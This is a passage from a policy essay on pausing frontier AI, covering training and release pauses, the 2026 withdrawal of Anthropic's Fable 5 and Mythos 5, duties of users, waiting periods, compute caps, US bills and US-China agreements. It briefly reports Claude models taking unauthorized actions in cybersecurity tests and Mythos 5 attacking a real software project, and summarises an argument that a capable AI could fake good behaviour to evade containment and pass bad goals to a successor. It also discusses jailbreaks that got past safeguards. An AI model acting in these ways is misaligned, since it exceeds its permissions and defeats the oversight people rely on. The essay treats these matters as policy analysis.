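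A lab would still have its duties even if its motive were proven to be commercial. A factory owner still has to install a filter even if he does so partly to embarrass a dirtier competitor, and the people downwind still benefit. But the motive is a reason to check the details, such as whether a rule covers large labs' internal models as strictly as a newcomer's first release.

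## Releasing and using existing models, and what users owe

A lab that stops training still has to decide whether to keep offering its finished models to customers. The signatories of the 2023 open letter would have let OpenAI go on selling GPT-4, but under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a lab would also restrict access to any model that resembled one that had failed a test. The lab's choice affects which models other people can use, study or misuse.

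### Stopping training and stopping release

A training pause stops labs from making stronger models, while a release pause stops them from releasing models they have already finished. Labs or governments can impose either one alone.

| | Releases continue | Releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Training continues** | The industry's normal state | Labs' private models pull ahead of public ones |
| **Training stops** | People find new uses for models that no longer improve | Neither the models nor the public's use of them advances |

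In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did something close to pausing training without pausing releases. Its Claude models had acted without permission during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security exit criteria before going back.

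Anthropic disclosed all this on 1 September and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), released upgraded versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos the same day. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and goes only to vetted partners, for work such as defending computer networks. Most of the paused training had resumed by then, but customers could not have known from Anthropic's products that it had stopped.

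Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes both leading labs as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. A lab that pauses training but keeps releasing models can do both for a while, especially if it has a finished model in reserve. Releasing that model during a pause would give the public, including criminals, a stronger model than they had before, although it would not advance the frontier because the model already exists. The parties to an agreement would therefore need to specify whether labs may release models during the pause that they finished before it.

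### Arguments for and against continued release

People benefit from existing models, which is the most obvious reason to keep them available. Elmore, who supports an international treaty to pause frontier development, imagines people using the pause to run proper trials of AI in cancer treatment.

Continued release also lets outsiders examine the models. Elmore points out that by the time academic papers pass peer review, the models they cover are usually at least a year old. Independent researchers could catch up during a pause if they still had access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and that this pressure disappears when a company uses a model only internally. Callender, in a forum post, thinks that without access to the models, much of the public would dismiss whistleblowers' warnings as hype.

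*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes piece from Lifland's forecasting group, argues that a release pause could even make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a lab uses an unreleased AI for research and it builds a more capable successor. If the first AI has bad goals, or serves only a few people at the top of the company, it can give its successor the same goals. Testing the successor before release would be too late, because an AI capable of taking over might also be able to fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it. The piece therefore advises against delaying release unless labs also slow development and internal use. It recommends that labs release models that can nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for research, which reverses the usual order.

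Bostrom advises pausing briefly just before full deployment, which would be too late if this argument is right. The two positions could be reconciled if "deployment" included the lab's own use, but a rule that covered only customers' use would not delay the lab's own use, which is the dangerous step.

There are also good arguments against release. Criminals can use a released model, and a lab can't undo what they have already done with it. The AI Futures author accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because gradual releases help a wide range of defenders prepare. Rivals can also use a released model in their own research or train their models on its answers, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside of release. This matters more in an agreed pause, because developers outside the agreement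 could use the paused labs' products to catch up.

Sales also bring in money that labs can spend on larger models when the pause ends. But serving customers takes chips that labs could otherwise use for training. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, notes that Anthropic had planned to drop Fable from its subscriptions because it was short of computing power, and wonders whether keeping it there would force the company to cut back on training. During a pause, this demand for chips is a modest safeguard, since a lab that wanted to cheat with a large training run would have to take chips away from paying customers.

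Labs should usually keep existing models available during a pause that also covers their internal research. The case for withdrawal is much stronger when a model gives ordinary people a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere, such as help in making a biological weapon. It is weakest when a lab withdraws a model from the public but keeps using it to build the next one.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

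The closest thing to a release pause so far began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and, when this failed, turned to export controls. The export control order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers.

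On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote on the first night of the controls that the pause AI safety experts had long wanted "may finally have happened", but it was a pause only in release.

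The order slowed some people's work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that many companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own software. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to reverse the order, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". The European Union negotiated for weeks to gain access to Mythos, then lost it within days.

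It's less clear whether Anthropic's research slowed. The order also covered the company's foreign employees, so it restricted the lab's internal work more than an ordinary release pause would. The AI Futures author thinks it may have delayed internal use of the model but did not delay development. Even a complete loss of internal access would have delayed research only slightly. If the new model made research 1.5 times as fast as the older models did, researchers limited to the older models for the 19 days would have done 19 days' work instead of the equivalent of 28.5. They could make up the difference in about six days once the new model came back.

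If the controls had lasted, the effect might have been larger. Albergotti argued that a general rule of this kind would make frontier models unprofitable to build, and perhaps illegal, given how many foreigners work at the labs. But the brief ban seems not to have worried investors much. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban barely changed its central forecast for the IPO date, and Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks earlier than that forecast.

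The order probably did little to stop attackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

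The withdrawal produced better safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. However, it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company could have done this work while Fable stayed on sale, though perhaps less quickly.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting models just before release, as such orders do, does not slow the frontier, and that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone relies on. Later events support the second point. In July, after the controls had ended, the UK AI Security Institute ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. If the controls had stayed in place, the institute might never have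 discovered this, while Anthropic could have kept using the model internally.

Nineteen days was too short a time to show how wide the gap between private and public models might become. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* predicts that it will grow, because a company with sole use of an AI that speeds up research has a strong incentive to keep that advantage. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that storing a powerful model's weights creates a risk of theft, even if the company withholds the model from customers.

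### What people have yet to make of existing models

The 2023 signatories hoped for a long "AI summer", in which society would enjoy the models it already had and adapt to them. This would be worthwhile only if people had not yet made full use of those models, and there is good evidence that they haven't.

In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not keep pace either. Even with more code, somebody still had to decide what to build, test it and get it to customers.

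A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let f be the share of the work behind a release that consists of coding, and suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%) while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/2.8)

For this to equal 1.3, f has to be about 36%. If a future model made coding instantaneous, releases would be only 56% above their level before AI. But if firms kept today's models and halved the rest of the work, releases would be 123% above that level. The calculation counts all the extra code as a gain in coding speed, which is generous, since some of it may be worthless. Even so, once a model has sped up one part of a job, users can gain more by improving the other parts than by waiting for a better model.

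The economic historian Paul David found a similar delay with electricity. Power stations opened in American cities in the early 1880s, but factories saw no large gains in productivity until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. Large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out their buildings to suit the flow of work.

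But electric motors and power supplies also improved during those decades, so some of the gains came from better technology. Similarly, a stronger AI model might do the testing and planning itself, so firms would need to reorganise less. A pause would postpone such gains, but firms could use the time to make changes they tend to put off when they expect a better model in a few months.

### More harm from the same models

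Criminals can get better at using existing models too. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking software originally written to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

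Lower costs can increase the harm from attacks even if the AI model behind them hasn't improved. An attack is profitable on average when p × G > c, where p is its chance of success, G is the amount the attacker would gain and c is the cost of trying. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If each attempt costs £1,000, attackers profit only from targets that would yield more than £100,000. If AI cuts the cost to £100, that threshold falls to £10,000, and many small firms that criminals used to ignore become worth attacking.

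Attackers may also learn to use a given model sooner than defenders do. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is likely in part because attackers don't mind breaking things, while a hospital that lets an agent repair its live systems risks shutting down a ward.

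A pause in capabilities would nevertheless help defenders in the long run. Suppose the best available model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used program. Once the program's developers have run that model over their code and fixed what it found, an attacker with the same model will find very little. Each stronger model would reveal more flaws, which developers would again have to fix before attackers used them. Developers have begun this work. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on most servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

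Fixes protect only the organisations that install them, so attacks would probably increase early in a pause and decline later as slower organisations caught up. A pause would still remove one source of danger. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) warns in its summary that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

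### Does one user's choice matter?

Users include individuals, firms that build products on AI models, researchers who study them, and public bodies such as hospitals and ministries. Very little of the literature on pauses discusses what they owe. Elmore asks whether world leaders could consult AI without compromising their judgment, but leaves the question open. Any list of users' duties therefore has to draw on consumer ethics, computer security and older debates about automation, and nobody has tested one in a real pause.

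Users have made no promise to one another, and most can't affect a lab by themselves. Someone who pays $20 a month to a developer outside the pause can reasonably ask what difference that payment makes.

In 2011, the philosopher Shelly Kagan answered a similar question about whether one person's purchase of meat makes a difference. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so on average each purchase adds one chicken. If a developer outside the pause has a million subscribers, and their payments together bring its next model forward by six months, each subscriber brings it forward by about 16 seconds on average.

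Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that businesses have slack that absorbs small changes in demand, so one customer's chance of changing a business's decision may be much smaller than the average effect per customer suggests. The objection applies well to AI developers, whose plans probably depend more on what investors expect than on a few subscriptions. Users therefore have at most a weak duty to choose one developer over another, and a modest saving or a real need can outweigh it.

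A large customer, such as a ministry or a big bank, can't plausibly say that its choice of developer makes no difference. On the same assumptions, a firm that spends $2.4 million a year counts for as much as 10,000 subscribers, and brings the model forward by nearly two days. Governments can spend far more, and they can switch developers quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, about three months after blacklisting the company.

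### Staying with the paused labs and within their limits

The argument for staying with labs that pause is that customers who leave punish restraint and help fund rivals that refuse it. June 2026 showed how hard staying would be for many users. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, compares prices for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. Fable 5 cost $50, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model, cost $3.48. Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models.

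Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7% in the week it released and withdrew Fable to 17.6% at the end of June. Over the same weeks, the share of GLM, a family of Chinese models, rose from nothing to 6.7%. GLM's developer had just released a new version, so the withdrawal explains only part of the shift. Users also switch between American labs. In July, Willison thought OpenAI was winning customers simply because nobody knew how long Anthropic's subscriptions would include Fable.

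It would be unreasonable to expect a small clinic in a poor country to pay fourteen times as much to support a pause. The clinic could instead download an existing open model and run it on its own machines, which pays the developer nothing directly. Downloads make a developer look more popular to investors, but they contribute much less to the next model than a large contract would.

A user can also undermine a pause without switching to another developer. An AI summer is meant for finding new uses for existing models, but a firm could link thousands of copies of one into a system for designing stronger AI. A reasonable test is whether the agreement would forbid the work if a paused lab did it. Under this test, a company may build a better tool for reading medical scans, but it may not take a contract to do research that the lab is forbidden to do itself. Buying illegally resold access is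 also wrong, because it hides the buyer from the lab's monitoring and supports a market that attackers use.

Users' duty to respect limits depends partly on whether the limits are sensible. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction can "push workarounds into less transparent channels". A programmer whose harmless requests keep triggering Fable's classifier has a legitimate complaint. The right response is to report the error or use a weaker model, but a lab that ignores such reports should expect users to look for ways round its safeguards.

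### Reporting failures

An individual can make much more difference by reporting a failure than by choosing a developer. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million tasks. A lab that runs 100,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Customers who together run ten million tasks will see it about ten times. If users report one failure in ten, the chance that the lab hears of at least one is 63%, and if they report half, it is over 99%. A single report may be enough for the lab to find the fault, and sending it takes a few minutes.

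When Anthropic brought Fable back, it opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for judging them. The draft criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover.

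A shared scale would help because a jailbreak report can have consequences far beyond what its author intended. Amazon's researchers found a technique that, according to Anthropic, exposed nothing unusual, and within days every customer had lost access to the model. Researchers who expect that response may not report what they find. Those who do report a jailbreak should try the same requests on weaker models and include the results, so that officials can see how much the jailbreak adds to what those models already provide. Security researchers usually give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and the same practice would suit most jailbreaks.

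Users have less reason to report if the lab does nothing with the information. In an agreed pause, the parties could send reports to the embedded evaluators as well as to the lab, so that the lab couldn't suppress an embarrassing one.

### Defensive uses first

If attackers and defenders have the same models, it matters who makes good use of them first. Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos to look for software flaws before the public had a similar model. Bloomberg Government reports that in early June the company opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Organisations with this early access have some duty to use it on software that other people depend on, and to share the fixes, because general release was delayed partly for their benefit.

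Most users will never have that kind of access. Their part is to install updates promptly and replace software that nobody maintains any more. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so an organisation that waits a month to install it is easier to attack than it was before the fix came out. A hospital or water company that waits puts its patients or customers at risk, and they have no say in the decision.

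"Defence first" shouldn't become an excuse for restricting models to a small group, because smaller companies have systems to protect too. The longer a pause lasts, the weaker the case for giving large firms a head start, because they will have had time to fix the security flaws that current models can find.

### Keeping skills and fallbacks

Fable's customers had no notice in June. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and it took effect immediately. The company's other models stayed available, so most customers could fall back on an older one. Alaga and Schuett's scheme could take away older models as well, which might leave customers without that option.

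People also lose skills they stop using. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics adopted the tool to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Still, a hospital would want to know about a decline like this before it suddenly lost access to its AI.

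Airlines have faced this problem for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode the skills they would need in an emergency. A hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI, and a bank could practise working for a day without its AI agents. Such practice is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for work where a failure would hurt people.

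Keeping a fallback can conflict with staying loyal to the paused labs, because the most convenient substitute may come from a developer outside the pause. An older model from the same lab, a model from another paused lab or an open model already on the user's own computers would avoid the conflict. Where a sudden loss of service could cause deaths, an organisation should use any substitute that keeps the service running, even one from a developer that hasn't paused.

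### Use during a plateau

In a technical plateau, users have no paused labs to support and no agreement to undermine, so they can buy from whoever offers the best service. They still have as much reason to report faults, fix software and keep their skills as they would in an agreed pause.

In a plateau, most of the change would come from firms reorganising their work around models that no longer changed every few months. Fable's users had complained that its safeguards were too broad, so labs with no better model to sell might loosen their safeguards to attract customers. They might also reduce monitoring. Heath (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's expanded internal monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. If monitoring customers needed a similar amount of extra computing power, it would be hard to justify in a price war. In an agreed pause,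 by contrast, labs could promise one another to keep their safeguards and monitoring.

Once open models had caught up with the frontier, no lab or government could withdraw them, because thousands of people would already have downloaded them. Society would then have to rely mainly on users and defenders to limit misuse. Firms would depend on AI more deeply, because a tool that stays the same for years is worth building into every procedure. If somebody then found the missing idea and capabilities jumped, those firms might have to redo years of adaptation in a few months, while criminals were learning to use the new models.

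## What policymakers owe

Labs can make promises and users can report faults, but only governments can stop a company that never agreed to hold back. Because governments also act for the people whom labs put at risk without asking, they have at least as strong a duty as the labs to prevent harm. During a pause, they have to make restraint possible, make use of the time and decide how the pause ends.

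Policymakers have to start much of this work before any pause begins. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Schiff (2026), a US senator, writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed on social media by leaving the companies to regulate themselves.

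### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlines a federal law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the alignment, monitoring and security risks of each new frontier model when they began to train it and when they began to use it internally. They would disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
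3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing risk is immature. He would still rather have officials make those calls than companies with a financial interest in the outcome.

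### How much time a waiting period buys

The wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37. Lifland's estimates are similar but come from the same group's model, so they are not independent confirmation.

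The delay is modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of w days, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken w/s days with the new one, so they lose

w × (1 − 1/s) days per generation.

If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to Gould and Bostock's figure. To delay research by a year over six generations, the wait would have to be about six months. If labs trained a new model every four months, a six-month wait would leave researchers working two models behind, so a somewhat shorter wait might be enough.

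The formula also shows that a waiting period slows research most when AI is accelerating it most. If a new model made research five times as fast, the same 60-day wait would set research back by 48 days. This is the policy's main attraction, because Amodei wants it to restrain recursive self-improvement.

If regulators decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable by comparing it with the version just before it, a lab could improve its model in small steps and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one the lab was using 60 or 90 days earlier.

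### Caps on research computing power

Lifland disagrees with Amodei's fifth principle. To apply it, officials would have to judge whether a lab's safety work had kept up with its model's abilities, and nobody can yet measure that well. He prefers a cap on the computing power labs may use for AI research, because inspectors can count chips and hours.

California may test this approach. On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which combines a cap on research computing power with a waiting period. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply from 1 April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and had trained at least one very large model. These developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research, which includes training, experiments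 and running AI agents. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could slow AI development meaningfully, but they are not neutral, because they have advised one of its sponsoring groups.

Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of a cap's effect. If a lab halved its research computing power and kept the same human staff, its software progress would slow to about 73% of its former speed. If AI agents did all the research and ran on the same capped chips, progress would slow to 50%. Like a waiting period, a cap works better as AI takes over more of the research.

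A percentage cap unfairly favors companies that run large fleets of chips for customers. Such a company could use more chips for research than a smaller rival could, and could raise its allowance by buying more chips for customers. Large cloud companies would therefore accept a percentage cap more readily than labs with few products would. A fixed limit for every lab would remove that advantage, but it would hurt the biggest companies most, and they have the most lobbyists to oppose it.

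Leicht predicted that political bargaining would remove limits on internal use. Becker's bill is early evidence against the prediction, though bills often lose their strictest parts before becoming law.

### What the bills in Congress would allow

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence outright.

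| Bill | What the government could stop | On what showing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Models that officials find dangerous | Outside organisations evaluate the model, but it has no binding federal standard to meet | No Republican sponsor for the revised version |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | The developer has to obtain approval first | Introduced on 3 December |
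| SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | The use or release of dangerous models, and overly fast growth in capabilities | A model fails government standards, or the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits | None for each model, because the law forbids the whole type | Introduced in September |

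Targeted News Service dates Schiff's bill to 3 December, a month before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on pacing. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's office for testing AI, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would also have its own evaluators inside the companies, whereas the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations.

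The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If a new frontier model came every four months, labs would train four more generations before the limits applied. Congress could shorten the delay by introducing the waiting period first, since it requires far less administration than a full set of safety standards.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Sanders and Casar's ban would be permanent and would come with a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) adds that the bill would pause advanced AI development. Because the ban covers a type of system, officials would have to prove that a particular model was the forbidden type, not that it was dangerous. A lab could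 dispute the classification for years.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters because evaluators will often be unsure. Suppose they think a new model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer that has to show the model is acceptably safe will probably fail and have to wait, but if officials have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, they will fail and the developer can go ahead.

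A bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have put the burden on the government to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk ("Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", The Next Web, October 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for a power to block models that present an "unacceptable risk", which is a much easier standard to meet. Lawmakers should pay more attention to the text a company lobbies for than to its chief executive's essays, and the next draft will show whether Anthropic has changed its position.

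On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate their minimum demands. They want the government to set binding safety standards, independent evaluators to test models before both internal and public use, and states to remain free to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act lacks binding standards. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three demands.

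The FRONTIER Act has lost support over the question of state powers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, whose Republican sponsor wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones. He has not joined Trahan's revision. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, takes the other side and calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts federal override of state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposed framework.

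In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. California is unusually well placed to do so because most of the leading American labs are based there. But no state can negotiate a pause with China or give the labs the antitrust protection that an agreement among them might need.

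### The voluntary testing framework

The federal government already tests some models. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) explains that a June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but officials forced Fable 5 off the market that same month, and the article calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

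In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei argues that the order should have gone further and made testing compulsory for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate AI research. The timing is also a problem, because a model may have helped build its successor by 30 days before its own release.

Secrecy makes the framework worse even where officials use it well. If nobody outside the government knows why it cleared one model and delayed another, rivals can't learn what safety standard they have to meet, and the public can't tell whether the decision was based on safety or politics. The White House has since moved towards firmer demands, and its SI (Super Intelligence) Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

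### First steps with China

An American law would restrain only the companies the United States can regulate, and the American lead limits how long they can wait without falling behind. Amodei therefore wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The agreements he has in mind range from narrow bans to a shared limit on the speed of AI development.

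It makes sense for governments that distrust each other to start with a narrow agreement, because each loses little if the other cheats. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to slow its research or admit inspectors.

Another step is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during a Chinese state visit in September 2026 and Amodei welcomed. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the 1967 Middle East war to explain their naval movements. An AI hotline could similarly stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, though it can't show whether either country is training a forbidden model.

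Governments could start preparing now for stricter agreements. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that early research and changes in national policy can make later agreements easier to verify by reducing costs and security concerns. He expects severe political resistance to detailed rules on AI in mobile military devices, so an agreement on large data centres is a more realistic goal than one on drones.

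Amodei also backs three American bills on chips and exports. One of them, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Its sponsors wanted to prevent smuggling, but a treaty would need the same technology. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a customer, Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing of any diversion. Treaty inspectors would struggle to count every company's chips if a chipmaker can lose track of the ones it sells.

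### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a deal called Plan A. They let AI grow quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are as good as the best human experts, and use the pause for alignment research.

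Rodriguez and Cox write that countries would limit growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), countries would check on each other by having inspectors track 98.5% of AI chips at audited sites, using technology that would take one or two years to develop. The plan assumes it would take about ten years for anyone to assemble enough computing power without inspectors noticing.

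If the world had 20 million advanced AI chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000 untracked chips, enough to fill a very large data centre. They would probably belong to many different owners, though, and a government that gathered them in one place would need a great deal of electricity and would risk discovery.

Each country would also keep its newest computers where the other could destroy them. A government that broke the deal could expect to lose the machines it needed to benefit from cheating. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that either country could then easily cripple the other's economy, and might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' computers.

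This objection gets stronger as the scenario goes on. Only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37, so the country would depend on its computers for almost everything. Nuclear deterrence also leaves each side able to devastate the other, but neither side's factories depend on the other's restraint to keep running from day to day.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if countries adopted it. The group recommends the plan because it thinks every alternative is worse.

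### A treaty that would stop sooner

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, includes the full text of a draft treaty. Lifland calls it Plan S. Countries would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, 20 times the threshold for the ban. People could keep using existing models.

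The treaty's parties would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. Anyone who owned chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to find equipment far smaller than a missile factory. A low limit leaves a wide margin for error, but it applies to many more universities and companies.

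If a party broke the agreement, the others could respond with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on data centres. The treaty's drafters admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, but they think racing would be worse. The threat of force might deter a small country, but a threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States could start a catastrophic war. A breach by either of these two powers would more likely end the agreement than lead to an attack.

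### If China will not slow

The usual objection to these plans is that China will keep developing frontier AI, though even Lifland would have American labs resume if it did.

Some evidence suggests that China might negotiate. It agreed to the hotline and the statement on nuclear weapons, and in 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. These steps required little of China, however, so they show only that Chinese officials are willing to talk.

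The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under a 1987 missile treaty. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and monitored its gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A forbidden training run is harder to recognise than a missile, but few people in 1980 would have expected either government to agree to such inspections.

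American officials can learn more about China's intentions by making a specific offer than by arguing about them at home. To make that offer, they need verification equipment that works and a domestic law that lets the United States meet its obligations under the agreement.

### Building evaluators and defences

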